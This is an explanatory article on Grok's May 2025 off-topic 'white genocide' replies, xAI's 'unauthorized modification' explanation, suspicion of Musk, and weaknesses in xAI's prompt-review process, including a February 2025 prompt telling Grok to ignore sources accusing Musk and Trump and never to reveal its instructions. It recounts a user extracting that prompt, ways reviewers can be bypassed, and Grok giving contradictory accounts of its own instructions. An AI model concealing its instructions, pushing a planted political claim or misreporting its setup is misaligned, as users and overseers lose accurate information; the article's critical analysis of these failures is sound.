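# Public doubts about xAI's explanation for Grok's "white genocide" replies

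## What Grok did in May 2025 and what xAI said about it

For several hours on Wednesday 14 May 2025, the chatbot Grok answered questions about baseball, television and dogs with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Grok is made by xAI, an artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023. Late the next day, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt but did not say who made it. Many people did not believe this explanation or thought it left out most of what they wanted to know, and a good number suspected or joked that Musk had made the change himself.

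### Grok, X and the system prompt

Musk controlled both xAI and X, the former Twitter. xAI had bought X in March 2025, in a deal that AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025) put at $33 billion. (SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI in February 2026, and the business now goes by the name SpaceX Super Intelligence.)

Grok has its own app and website, but the trouble in May came from its reply bot on X. When a user tags @grok under a post with a question like "is this real?", the bot answers in public, often in under 450 characters, according to PolitiFact. By that spring, X users had been asking it to settle their arguments for months, as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes, so people saw its strange answers immediately.

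A system prompt is text that a developer places before the user's message to direct how a chatbot answers. Users normally don't see it. It might set the bot's tone, rule out a subject or specify how to handle a disputed one. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* gives the example of Microsoft's 2023 chatbot Sydney, which had hidden instructions to keep its answers short and to decline jokes that could hurt a group of people.

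Training a model sets its weights, the many numbers that determine how it continues a piece of text, and changing them takes time and computing power. The system prompt is separate from the weights. Software puts it before each incoming question, and the model continues from the combined text. Once somebody saves a new version of the prompt, it applies from the next question, so the bot's behaviour can change within minutes and change back just as fast.

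The method is crude, though. Language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts" but predict the next word, according to Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics and machine learning at George Washington University. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) quoted him on a later Grok scandal, but his point applies to language models generally. An instruction is additional text that influences the answer, along with the user's question and everything the model learned in training.

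### What the bot posted

When one user asked how many times HBO had changed its name, Grok answered (twice since 2020) and then, with no transition, started a paragraph on "white genocide". Another user wanted a post by Pope Leo XIV explained in terms of the video game *Fortnite*. Grok advised dropping your weapons and building a base with your squad, then turned to farm attacks in South Africa and "Kill the Boer", an anti-apartheid song whose title refers to white farmers. *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) reproduced both replies at length. Grok made the same kind of shift when asked about the salary of the baseball player Max Scherzer, in a reply that Platformer repeats from *Wired*.

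Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tested Grok by posting a photo she had taken at the Westminster dog show and asking "is this true?" Grok's answer opened with the white genocide claim. She told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsday (2025), that someone had evidently "hard-coded" the response. Chatbot output usually varies, but these replies kept making nearly identical points whatever the user had written. She also thought whoever did it had made a mistake that caused the subject to come up far more often than intended.

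Two other computer scientists reached a similar view before xAI gave any explanation. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta told 404 Media that text placed in front of every user's message would produce this kind of clumsy effect on replies to all kinds of questions. Altering the model's weights would have been subtler, he said, affecting only relevant questions, and would have taken much longer. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also pointed to the system prompt, but he did not rule out botched fine-tuning (further training on a small set of new examples) or the technique behind Golden Gate Claude. In that 2024 demonstration, the AI company Anthropic amplified a concept inside its model until the model brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in answer to almost anything.

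It is easy to come away from the headlines thinking that Grok spent the day asserting a genocide. Some replies did lean that way. Under a photo of a grassy landscape, the bot declared that "distrust in mainstream denials of targeted violence is warranted", in a reply that Axios' *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans* (2025) took from NBC. But many others hedged or pushed back:

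- The HBO reply noted that courts and experts put farm attacks down to general crime, and professed scepticism about "both narratives".
- The Pope reply mentioned that courts dismiss the genocide claim as a myth, then called the truth "murky".
- A reply about the baseball player Gunnar Henderson, which 404 Media printed, ended by finding "no conclusive evidence of genocide".
- A reply about enterprise software called the evidence "conflicting", in a Bloomberg story that TechCentral republished.

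*Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Faces Backlash Over White Genocide Claims* (Thompson, 2025) quotes Grok's reply to a question about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. In it, Grok wrote that it was "instructed to accept white genocide as real", then began the next sentence with "Yet". If Grok was given that instruction, it brought the subject into unrelated conversations but often failed to make Grok endorse the claim, probably because the underlying model tended to reject it. When *Fortune* asked about the claim on Thursday, after the odd replies had stopped, Grok answered that no credible evidence supported it.

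The replies stopped within hours and many were deleted, so much of the surviving record consists of screenshots and quotations in the press. Aric Toler, a *New York Times* reporter, was the first to document the behaviour, on 14 May, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). That evening, Axios described similar screenshots from "the past few days" but had not been able to verify them. Those dates would put some replies before the change that xAI later described.

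### The claim, and the week in which it surfaced

"White genocide" is the theory of a plot to wipe out white people. Proponents of the South African version cite the murders of white farmers as evidence. Those murders do happen, but South Africa has one of the highest murder rates in the world, and Straight Arrow News' *Musk's Grok giving unsolicited comments about 'white genocide' in South Africa* points out that the violence affects every group.

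The theory lacks evidence of a plot or of selection by race. Axios reports that a South African court found in February 2025 that the genocide claims were untrue. According to Nolan and Smith's summary, police data suggest that farm attacks affect people of all races and that the motive in the vast majority of cases is theft. They also cite a 2018 analysis by the Southern Poverty Law Center, an American civil rights group, which found that white South Africans, roughly 9% of the population, were underrepresented among murder victims.

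On Monday 12 May, two days before the replies, a first group of Afrikaners (white South Africans mostly of Dutch descent) had arrived in the United States as refugees. CNN's *A rogue employee was behind Grok's unprompted white genocide mentions* gives their number as 59. The Trump administration had suspended other refugee resettlement, and President Trump justified the exception by saying that a genocide was taking place. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had been posting similar claims for years. The timing suggests why somebody might have wanted Grok to address the topic that week, but it doesn't show who.

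### xAI's statement, clause by clause

xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day and then posted a statement on X on the evening of Thursday 15 May, California time. It was up by 9:50 PM there, since Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) has a time stamp of 4:50 AM UTC on the 16th. (This is why some accounts date the statement to Friday.) The full text appears in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. It is short, and the wording repays some attention.

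xAI put the change at "approximately 3:15 AM PST" on 14 May. California was on daylight time in May, so the abbreviation is slightly off. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide* read it as ordinary clock time, which makes it 6:15 AM in New York.

xAI said the change was to the prompt of the "Grok response bot" on X, meaning the reply bot and not the underlying model. This fits what Guzdial and Riedl had guessed from the replies alone. xAI deserves some credit for confirming that a person had given its chatbot a political instruction, which was more embarrassing than vaguely blaming a glitch.

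xAI described the instruction only vaguely, saying that the change had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and had violated the company's "internal policies and core values". The statement mentions neither South Africa nor genocide, so a reader who had missed the previous day's news could not have worked out the topic or the intended response.

xAI then wrote that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". It was claiming that it already required a second person to approve prompt changes before they went live, and conceding that someone had bypassed this requirement.

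xAI also said it had conducted "a thorough investigation". Fewer than 43 hours passed between the change and Bloomberg's story about the statement, so the investigation was quick. It could still have been thorough, because a company that keeps proper logs can trace an edit in minutes. But xAI published no findings beyond the sentences already quoted, so nobody outside the company can judge how thorough it was.

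xAI then made three promises. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could review and comment on every change. It would add "checks and measures" to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review. It would also set up a round-the-clock monitoring team to deal with bad answers that automated systems had missed. xAI published the first prompts straight away, and they included an instruction not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media".

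### What the statement left out

xAI did not identify the person who made the change, or say whether it knew who it was. It gave no motive. VentureBeat remarked at the time that a political stunt, a protest by a disgruntled employee and a bad experiment all remained possible. Nor did xAI explain how the person got round the review, which matters a good deal for anyone trying to work out who could have done it.

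Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI had also not said what happened to the personnel involved. CNN asked xAI whether it had suspended or dismissed anyone and whether it planned to name the person involved, but had received no answer by the time CNN published its story.

xAI's statement did not include the text of the change. The only version in circulation came from Grok, which produced the alleged wording for the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci. Platformer warned its readers not to rely on it, since chatbots make things up. The warning looks sound, because Grok gave different people different stories. It told *Fortune* that its creators at xAI had explicitly directed it to accept the "white genocide" narrative. When CNBC asked whether it had been programmed to promote "white genocide", it said no, according to Engadget. The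 wording Tufekci received is compatible with xAI's description and could still be roughly right, but nothing public confirms it.

### Where "rogue employee" came from

xAI's statement doesn't contain the phrase "rogue employee," though most people remember the company blaming one and its account is usually called "the rogue-employee explanation." xAI mentioned employees only once, in its promise to stop them from changing the prompt without review. That promise hints at an insider, and Gizmodo noted that xAI strongly suggested one was responsible without ever calling the person an employee. Read strictly, the wording would also fit a contractor, an executive or the owner.

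The label "rogue employee" seems to have come from Grok. A user replied to xAI's announcement by asking Grok whether it had been put in timeout, and it answered that "some rogue employee at xAI tweaked my prompts without permission". NDTV's *A rogue employee tweaked my prompts* (2025) prints the reply at length, along with a later one in which Grok wrote that "xAI's statement makes it sound like an internal employee screw-up" and said it had no name for the employee. Grok was apparently interpreting xAI's public statement, and there is no sign that it had inside information.

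News outlets then attributed the phrase "rogue employee" to xAI. CNN wrote in its opening sentence that xAI blamed a "rogue employee", but the only quotation in the story containing those words is from Grok. NDTV and The Daily Beast's *Musk's xAI Scrambles to Explain Its Chatbot's White Genocide Rants* did the same.

The phrase "rogue employee" had also been used about an earlier incident. In February 2025 somebody at xAI edited Grok's prompt so that it would ignore sources accusing Musk and Trump of spreading misinformation, and the co-founder Igor Babuschkin did blame an employee that time. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, summarised him as blaming a "rogue employee", but she quotes him saying more mildly that an employee had pushed a change "that they thought would help" without asking anyone for confirmation.

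## Mockery of xAI and the suspicion that Musk was involved

Two widely quoted comments on the affair came from Paul Graham, who co-founded the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both posted before xAI had explained anything, and Altman was making fun, in advance, of whatever excuse it might offer. Nolan and Smith quoted them in a story time-stamped 11:08 AM Eastern on Thursday 15 May, and xAI's statement did not appear until that evening in California. Later round-ups made this order unclear. *The week in Musk*, from the newsletter Musk Watch, for instance, quotes the statement and then mentions that Altman had been mocking Grok, so a reader could easily suppose that he was laughing at the statement itself.

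### Graham's patch and Altman's joke

Graham wrote that Grok's replies seemed to him like "the sort of buggy behavior you get from a recently applied patch", in a post that Neowin's *Altman mocks Musk's Grok AI over its sudden 'white genocide' obsession* (2025) reproduces in full. A patch is a small change to software already in use. xAI's statement that somebody had just edited the prompt supported his guess.

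Graham added that he hoped he was wrong, because he thought it would be "really bad" if the owners of popular chatbots had them "editorialized on the fly". He could have been right about the patch even if nobody in charge had editorialized, since developers patch chatbots all the time, often for mundane reasons. Platformer cites a line in the prompt for Anthropic's chatbot Claude stating that Trump is president, which Claude needed because its training data stopped in October 2024. xAI in effect conceded the patch but, by calling it unauthorized, denied that the people in control were behind it. Most of the later argument was about that denial.

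Altman reposted Graham's comment and added his own, which begins like a corporate statement. It says there were many ways this could have happened and "I'm sure xAI will provide a full and transparent explanation soon." Then it abruptly changes the subject, as Grok had been doing in conversations about baseball, and says the matter can only be "properly understood in the context of white genocide in South Africa". It breaks off mid-word, with an AI "programmed to be maximally truth seeking and follow my instr…" Musk had himself described Grok as "maximally truth-seeking" that March, as The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Explains Why it Rants about 'White Genocide'* points out. The last few words are the sharpest part of the joke, since a chatbot can't be maximally truth-seeking if it also has to follow instructions to repeat something untrue.

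Altman was not a neutral observer. He and Musk had co-founded OpenAI and then fallen out, their companies competed, and Musk was suing OpenAI at the time, alleging that it had strayed from its philanthropic mission. Nothing in the post suggests that Altman knew what had happened inside xAI. He didn't accuse Musk of making the edit, though he plainly expected xAI not to be fully candid about it.

Other people named Musk straight away. In another post that Neowin reproduces, an X user called evan loves worf wrote on 14 May, "Oh my god Elon programmed Grok to talk about white genocide". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, asked whether Grok had "mind-melded with its owner". He had warned in February that Musk would try to use Grok to manipulate what people think. He had based that warning partly on a Grok answer that Musk shared in a screenshot, and he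 now admitted he was no longer sure the answer was genuine. He still thought that powerful people would sooner or later use language models for this kind of manipulation.

By the time xAI published its statement, then, many of its readers already had a suspect in mind.

### Reactions to the statement

xAI's failure to name anyone kept the jokes going. Gizmodo ran its story under the line "It's a real mystery who tinkered with Grok", and reported that people spent Thursday night joking about how late Musk stays up, since xAI had put the change at 3:15 in the morning. PC Gamer's *Someone flipped a switch on Elon Musk's Grok AI* told its readers not to hold their breath for any disciplinary action. It also thought the excuse sounded familiar, because xAI had given much the same one in February.

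Renée DiResta, who writes about propaganda and online influence, titled her piece *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, a joke from a sketch in the Netflix comedy *I Think You Should Leave*. In the sketch, a car shaped like a hot dog has crashed into a shop, and a man in a hot dog costume insists that he is as keen as anybody to find the driver.

DiResta also had a more serious complaint, that Musk did not acknowledge his own chatbot's political fixation after he had attacked Google over Gemini. In February 2024, Gemini's image generator had produced Black Founding Fathers and Asian Nazi soldiers, apparently because Google had overcorrected for stereotypes. Musk accused Google of "insane racist, anti-civilizational programming". The Google executive in charge of Gemini paused the feature, explained what had gone wrong and apologised, and Musk said that another senior executive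 had spent an hour on the phone reassuring him. When Grok malfunctioned, Musk posted about South African politics and his new character in the video game *Diablo*. A named xAI executive could have answered for Grok's replies, even though xAI maintained that somebody had broken its rules, whereas Google was answering for its own design decision.

### The circumstantial case against Musk

The jokes worked because Musk was an easy person to suspect, and Gizmodo set out the reasons in most detail.

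Musk had been posting for years that white South Africans were being persecuted. In July 2023 he asked South African President Cyril Ramaphosa on X why he was silent while people were "openly pushing for genocide" of whites. In March 2025 he claimed that South Africa would not let his satellite internet company, Starlink, operate there because he is not Black, which South African officials dispute. He was repeating the Starlink claim in the week of Grok's "white genocide" replies, according to PC Gamer.

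On Tuesday 13 May, the day before those outbursts, Musk shared a video of a South African road lined on both sides with hundreds of white crosses, and wrote "So many crosses". The account that posted the video claimed that each cross stood for a murdered white farmer. X users asked Grok whether this was true, and Grok answered that the crosses were the Witkruis Monument and commemorated farmers of any race. Grok seems to have got the place wrong. Trump showed Ramaphosa what looks like the same footage at the White House later that month, and fact-checkers traced it to a 2020 roadside protest in KwaZulu-Natal, held after robbers killed a farming couple there. But Grok was right on the point that embarrassed Musk, since the protest's organiser confirmed that the crosses honoured farmers of all races.

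Musk was already unhappy with Grok. Musk Watch reports that he had called it "embarrassing" the week before, after it tried to discredit right-wing attacks on George Soros and Bill Gates. Somebody then instructed Grok on the subject of South African farmers within about a day of it publicly contradicting Musk about them. This is the best evidence that Musk was involved, but it is weaker because the subject was so prominent. The first Afrikaner refugees were arriving in the United States that week and the "white genocide" claim was widely covered in the news, so many other people at xAI would have been thinking about it.

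Musk's later posts are weaker evidence. Platformer counted several more claims from him about South Africa on the Thursday. On the Friday he described the country's Black economic empowerment laws as "Apartheid version 2" and called for sanctions. He had been posting similar claims for months, so he would presumably have continued whether or not he had changed the prompt. His silence about Grok is weak evidence too, since an innocent owner might also prefer not to discuss an embarrassing failure.

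Musk also has a record of interfering with his own products. Gizmodo retells a story that Platformer broke in 2023. After President Biden's post about the Super Bowl received 29 million impressions and Musk's only 9 million, Musk flew back to Twitter's headquarters in San Francisco and demanded changes to the ranking algorithm. Users' feeds then filled up with his posts. The parallel is fair because in both cases a product had made him look bad in public. He got the ranking changed by pressing his staff, so if he was behind the Grok edit in May 2025, he may well have told somebody to make it rather than editing the prompt himself.

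Futurism's *Smoking Gun?* based its suspicion on Musk's character, calling him "exactly the kind of person who would do something like this", but conceded that nobody could yet say definitively what had caused the outbursts. Grok itself named Musk as the likely source, but it based this on his public statements, which were available to everyone. Gizmodo was also suspicious but wrote that "we don't have proof that Musk was involved". It thought it entirely possible that employees had seen Grok fact-check their boss and had tilted it in his favour without his asking.

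### The timing

Musk was travelling with Trump in the Middle East, not in California as the jokes about his bedtime assumed, so it was early afternoon where he was when the change was made. Gizmodo calculated that 3:15 AM Pacific daylight time was 1:15 PM in Doha. If xAI meant "PST" literally, as Pacific standard time, the change came an hour later, at 4:15 AM in California and 2:15 PM in Doha.

Musk's exact whereabouts are less clear. Gizmodo cites a 5:06 AM post from an account that tracks his private jet, which announced a landing in Doha, and concludes that he was about to land when the edit was made. But the post's timestamp doesn't give a time zone. The plane landed nearly two hours after the 3:15 edit if the time is Pacific, or more than an hour before it if the time is Eastern. Musk also may not have been on the plane.

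Even if Musk posted nothing on X around the time of the edit, that would prove little. He could easily go a couple of hours without posting while flying, sitting in an official meeting or having lunch. To interpret such a gap, one would need to know how often he goes that long without posting in the middle of a day. He could also have sent an employee an instruction in seconds, between posts or hours earlier.

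The timing rules out the defence that Musk must have been asleep. It also gives a slight reason to look for someone outside California, where most people were in bed. But engineers do work at night, and an employee could have been travelling too.

### Four explanations compared

At least three explanations are possible other than Musk being responsible. An employee might have made the change to please him. Someone might have made it to embarrass him, as sabotage or satire. Or a developer might have botched a well-meant edit.

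UnHerd, a British opinion site, gives the fullest account of the last of these, which it describes as a theory circulating online. In this theory, a developer notices that more and more people are asking Grok about "white genocide" and adds a rule that Grok should present the claim as controversial without dismissing it altogether. The system then applies the rule too literally and too often. The theory fits the many replies in which Grok called the claim disputed and gave both sides, as well as Jen Golbeck's view that whoever hard-coded the response had made a mistake.

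| | Musk ordered it | An employee wanted to please him | Sabotage or satire | A careless, well-meant edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok contradicted the "crosses" post the day before | Gives a motive | Gives a motive | Fits: suggests a sore spot | Fits: people were asking about the topic |
| The edit came at 3:15 AM in California, 1:15 PM in Qatar | Fits | Fits, if the employee was up late or away | Fits, on the same condition | Fits, on the same condition |
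| Grok raised the subject everywhere | Fits a rushed job | Fits a rushed job | Expected | Fits: this was the mistake |
| xAI called the edit "unauthorized" and contrary to its values | Awkward | Fits | Fits well | Fits, though harsh for a blunder |
| xAI named nobody and announced no punishment | Expected | Fits | A little surprising | Fits |

People talked most about the first three facts, but these do little to help decide between the explanations. The crosses episode favours the two in which somebody wanted Grok to agree with Musk, but only moderately, because much else was drawing attention to South Africa that week.

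xAI's own conduct separates them better. If Musk gave the order, the company's description of the change was at best misleading. (An edit that skipped review might be "unauthorized" in a narrow sense even if the owner had asked for it, but few readers would take the word that way.) If the culprit was a saboteur, it is odd that xAI didn't say so, because a hostile insider would have been a much better excuse than the vague one it gave. A company might still keep quiet on legal advice, or to avoid a fight with a former employee. The trouble is that both of these facts depend on xAI, one on its word and the other on its silence. A reader who trusts the company will rule out an order from Musk, and one who doesn't will see the silence as a sign that it was protecting him.

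The explanation that best fits the evidence is probably that an employee was trying to please Musk. That would supply a motive without requiring xAI to have deceived anyone. It also overlaps with the first explanation, because an owner who complains loudly enough about a product may not need to give an order, and an employee who acts on the complaint may honestly believe he has permission.

The text of the edit would help a great deal here. An instruction to accept the genocide claim as real, as in the version that Grok produced for Zeynep Tufekci, would make it hard to believe that the edit was well meant. An instruction to treat the claim as disputed would make UnHerd's theory much more plausible. xAI presumably has the text, since it said that it had investigated, but has not published it.

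### Later reporting

No later press report appears to have named the person who made the change.

The closest evidence on whether Musk was involved comes from a *New York Times* analysis of Grok's politics. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right*, a "staffer" had "unilaterally" added a warning about white genocide to the system prompt in May. If the *Times* had its own source for this, it would be evidence against Musk having ordered the change. But The Decoder's summary doesn't name the staffer or give a source, and the claim could just be a paraphrase of xAI's account.

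The same analysis also gives some support to the suspicion that Musk was involved. In June 2025 Grok told an X user that right-wing political violence in America tends to be deadlier than left-wing violence. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. By 6 July its prompt included an instruction to give "politically incorrect" answers, and when the *Times* asked that version about political violence, it associated the left with more violent incidents. This sequence, within two months of the May episode, makes it easier to believe that Musk would have wanted a change in May. But it also shows that he could get one openly, through his own staff, and it does not explain why anyone acting for him would have needed to bypass the company's review.

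## Code review and who could edit Grok's instructions

xAI said that somebody had "circumvented" its code review for prompt changes, but it never explained how. The word could cover several quite different events. To see which are plausible, it helps to know how a prompt change normally reaches a chatbot's users.

### How a prompt change should reach users

A system prompt is usually just a text file, and software companies have well-tested ways of changing text files safely. Lee (2025), in *Prompt Deployment Goes Wrong*, an outside engineer's post-mortem of the Grok affair, argues that companies should treat prompts as rigorously as they treat models, with version control, testing and gradual release. A careful process runs roughly as follows:

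1. An engineer proposes an edit in a shared repository, which records the old text, the new text and the engineer's name. Someone who can type straight into the live prompt can skip this step and all the later checks.
2. A second person reads the edit and approves it. This rule is only as strong as its enforcement. If the software refuses to release an unapproved edit, the engineer is stuck, but if the rule exists only on paper, anyone with access can ignore it.
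3. Somebody tests the new prompt on ordinary questions. A handful about baseball or television would probably have exposed the May edit.
4. The company releases the change in stages. In a shadow release, the new version answers copies of real questions but users don't see the answers. In a canary release, a small share of users get the new version first. An engineer in a hurry can send it to everybody at once.
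5. The system logs who released what, and when. A shared administrator account can defeat this, because the log then shows the account and not the person.
6. If the answers go wrong, engineers restore the previous version.

The May edit evidently got past the third and fourth steps, if xAI had them. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech told 404 Media that if a hidden instruction was the cause, xAI had deployed it "without sufficient testing". The last step was slow. 404 Media describes Grok as fixated on South Africa all afternoon, hours after the 3:15 AM edit.

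xAI's wording is about the second step, and there are at least three ways to get round an approver. The first is that nothing enforced the rule. On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, one commenter guessed that the prompt "might just be a textarea in some internal webform", in a thread that the site frontpage reproduces. The second is emergency access. Many companies let a few engineers change a live system without approval, because a serious failure in the middle of the night can't wait for a colleague to wake up. Someone could have used that access for an edit that was no emergency.

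The third is an order from a senior person. Another commenter in the same thread asked whether Musk had overridden the review policy and "merge[d] straight to master", that is, put the change directly into the main version of the code. An engineer who believes the owner wants a change immediately may also skip the review, or a reviewer may approve the change without argument. In the latter case the review would formally have taken place, so "circumvented" would be an odd word for it.

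### The February 2025 incident

xAI had already had trouble with a prompt change that February, a few days after it released Grok 3. Users had been getting Grok to name Musk as a leading spreader of misinformation on X. Then one user asked it to print all the instructions it was following when it answered the question "Who is the biggest disinformation spreader on X?", as eWeek reports. The list included an order to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

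The instruction also appeared in the reasoning that Grok displayed before answering. Even so, Grok called Musk a "notable contender" for the title, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog. As in May, an instruction inserted for a political purpose only partly worked.

Igor Babuschkin, xAI's head of engineering, answered critics on X on Sunday 23 February. He confirmed the instruction was real and said xAI had removed it as soon as users pointed it out. He blamed "an ex-OpenAI employee that hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and said he wished the person had asked him before pushing the change. eWeek quotes his explanation of the employee's motive: "They saw the negative posts on X and thought it would help."

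"Elon was not involved at any point," Babuschkin wrote of xAI's owner, in a post that The Independent's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI was specifically instructed not to say he spread* quotes. He added that "the system is working as it should", because xAI left its prompts open and users had been able to find the problem. He had a point, since many companies would have hidden the text. But The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that the same prompt instructed Grok never to display it. Babuschkin said that line was meant to keep the prompt from appearing in answers by accident.

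His account of the review is less clear. He said the employee had pushed the change without asking anyone for confirmation, which sounds as though there had been no review. But according to eWeek, he also said that code reviewers had missed it, and The Decoder adds that this happened before a larger update went live. Both statements can be true. The employee may have put one new line into a large batch of changes, and a reviewer may have approved the batch without noticing the line, while nobody asked the leadership about it.

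Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked on X, "People can make changes to Grok's system prompt without review?" Another user, Chet Long, answered that of course they couldn't, and that Babuschkin was doing damage control. VentureBeat quoted both replies. Either xAI was careless in not reviewing changes, or a lone employee could not be the whole explanation. Javi Soto, an OpenAI engineer, objected to managers publicly "throwing an employee under the bus." Although he worked for a competitor, his criticism was reasonable, and it might be part of the reason xAI said less about the culprit in May.

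### What changed between February and May

The May edit came eighty days after Babuschkin's posts. On xAI's own account, the two failures were different:

| | February 2025 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What happened to the review | Reviewers missed the change | Somebody circumvented the process |
| The text of the instruction | Users found it and xAI confirmed it | xAI has not published it |
| The person responsible | A former OpenAI employee, unnamed | No description |
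| The motive | To help, after negative posts | None given |
| Musk's involvement | Babuschkin denied it | The statement does not mention him |

A company can help inattentive reviewers by making prompt edits stand out, so that nobody can hide one in a larger update. To stop people from bypassing review, it has to prevent anyone from releasing an edit alone. xAI could therefore have done a good deal about the February problem and still been vulnerable in May.

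The February incident had already shown xAI that one employee could get a politically loaded instruction into the live product, and that the company might find out from its users. Futurism's *Grok AI Went Off the Rails After Someone Tampered With Its Code* (2025) called the May incident the second known time that somebody had altered Grok's answers on a subject connected to Musk. Sceptics including the reporter Max Zeff and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage treated the second failure as evidence about xAI's access controls, whoever was responsible.

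That argument is stronger than the case against Musk because it doesn't depend on who was responsible. An instruction that nobody had properly checked reached the public. If a junior employee made the edit, too many people had access, and if Musk ordered it, the controls did not restrain the person with the strongest views about what Grok should say.

A commenter in the Hacker News thread went further and argued that, by xAI's own logic, a rogue actor with access to Grok should be an even bigger scandal than a personal edit by Musk. Another replied that the intruder had only changed a setting in a bot on X, a much smaller breach than the underlying technology falling into foreign hands. The second commenter is right about the size of the breach, since someone who can edit a prompt can't necessarily copy or retrain the model. But the bot had a very large audience, and changing its prompt was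 enough to show them a political message.

A third commenter asked how many times somebody had changed the prompt more subtly without anyone noticing. This seems to be the most serious worry. People caught the May edit because it was absurd. If the same person had told Grok to favour one side slightly when users asked about South Africa, the replies would have looked ordinary, and quite possibly neither users nor xAI would have noticed.

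The February incident also bears on who was responsible in May. Babuschkin described an employee who saw Grok embarrassing Musk and tried to fix it unasked. If his account is true, it sets a precedent for the theory that someone in May wanted to please Musk. The missing denial in May is weaker evidence. Babuschkin was replying to individual critics in February, but the May text was a short corporate statement, and a company might well leave out a denial that would put its owner's name in the headlines.

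### Two meanings of "unauthorized"

xAI's phrase "unauthorized modification" could mean that the change broke a written rule, or that nobody in charge wanted it. These usually go together, but they can come apart.

xAI could truthfully call an edit to the prompt unauthorized even if Musk had ordered it, as long as the engineer who made it skipped the required review. The data scientist Max Woolf made roughly this point when he joked that xAI had relabelled a chief executive's edit as a review failure. Conversely, Babuschkin disowned the February instruction as contrary to xAI's values, even though reviewers may have approved it.

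In May xAI said that the change had violated its "internal policies" and "core values". If Musk had ordered the change, it could still have violated the policies, but the claim about values would be hard to defend, unless a company can hold values that its owner overrules. xAI could have removed the ambiguity with one sentence saying that no executive had requested or approved the edit.

The economist Justin Wolfers pointed out that xAI's statement left questions unanswered. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, asked xAI to explain its safeguards. That explanation would probably be more useful to Grok's users than the name of the person responsible, because a company can dismiss one person and still leave others with the same access. xAI promised only "additional checks and measures", without describing them. Futurism added that no AI transparency regulation required the company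 to keep its promises.

In xAI's defense, the company gave a time for the edit, identified the product affected, and admitted that its own control had failed, as an honest incident report would. A company that wanted to hide the cause could have blamed a software bug, and few outsiders could have disproved it. Leaving out the name of whoever made the edit is also normal. Many engineering teams write "blameless" reports because they believe people admit mistakes more readily when they don't expect public punishment.

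A blameless report leaves out the name of the person responsible but describes the mechanism in detail, including which permission let the edit through, why no alarm went off, and what the company has since changed. xAI left out both the name and the mechanism. Its statement reads like the start of an honest report, so a reader can believe what it says and still find it inadequate.

### Where the instruction may have been

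The best-known candidate for the missing text is the wording Grok gave Zeynep Tufekci. Defector's *Elon Musk's Idiot Chatbot Goes Full Boer* describes her screenshot, in which Grok claimed to quote its system prompt word for word. The text told Grok to take the South African "white genocide" claim as fact, and to see a racial motive behind both the farm attacks and the "Kill the Boer" chant. It also told Grok to "acknowledge the complexity of the issue" but to include this perspective "even if the query is unrelated". Grok said the instruction had been added on the Wednesday.

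The last clause of this text would explain the replies about baseball, and the one about complexity would explain much of the hedging. But one would also expect the text to fit if Grok had made it up afterward, since the strange replies were all over X by then. Tufekci herself warned that it might be a hallucination, meaning a plausible invention by the model.

Colin Fraser, a data scientist who works on trust and safety at Meta, thought that the wording was not genuine but that Grok had pieced together roughly what had happened. He suspected that the instruction was outside Grok's own system prompt, which could have been clean. In his hypothesis, described in Landymore's *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants*, a separate program with access to the web and X studies each post before Grok replies and writes a "Post Analysis", which is added to the text that Grok works from.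 Fraser thought somebody had given the instruction to that program, which then brought up "white genocide" whatever the post was about.

Fraser's evidence was that Grok had mentioned a Post Analysis in several replies. This still relies on Grok's description of its own workings, but an unusual term that recurs across conversations is a little more convincing than a single screenshot. Lee found the idea persuasive and called a change to a "post processing prompt" the likely cause. (Lee also wrote on 3 June that xAI had issued no official statement, but it had issued one more than two weeks earlier.) xAI's phrase "response bot's prompt" more naturally refers to the system prompt, though a company writing for the public might use it for any instruction in the chain.

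Guzdial and Riedl, who spoke to 404 Media, thought the system prompt was the more likely cause, but their reasoning doesn't rule out Fraser's explanation. A contaminated Post Analysis would also give the model text about "white genocide" with every question, and could produce the same irrelevant replies. Riedl's alternative, a botched round of fine-tuning, is harder to reconcile with xAI's account that the prompt was edited.

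Talking Points Memo's *Grok’s ‘White Genocide’ Responses Show How Generative AI Can Be Weaponized* reports that independent researchers obtained similar replies by putting a short text before each question that told the model to regard the "white genocide" claims as true and to cite chants like "Kill the Boer". Such experiments show that a few sentences are enough to cause the behaviour, but they can't show which sentences xAI's system contained or which part of the system supplied them.

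The location matters for code review, because a strict rule for one file doesn't help if someone can get the same result by editing another. There had been a hint of this in April, when Grok stopped naming Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected fine-tuning or some other hidden control. A change in Grok's search results might also explain it.

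### Why Grok's own account is weak evidence

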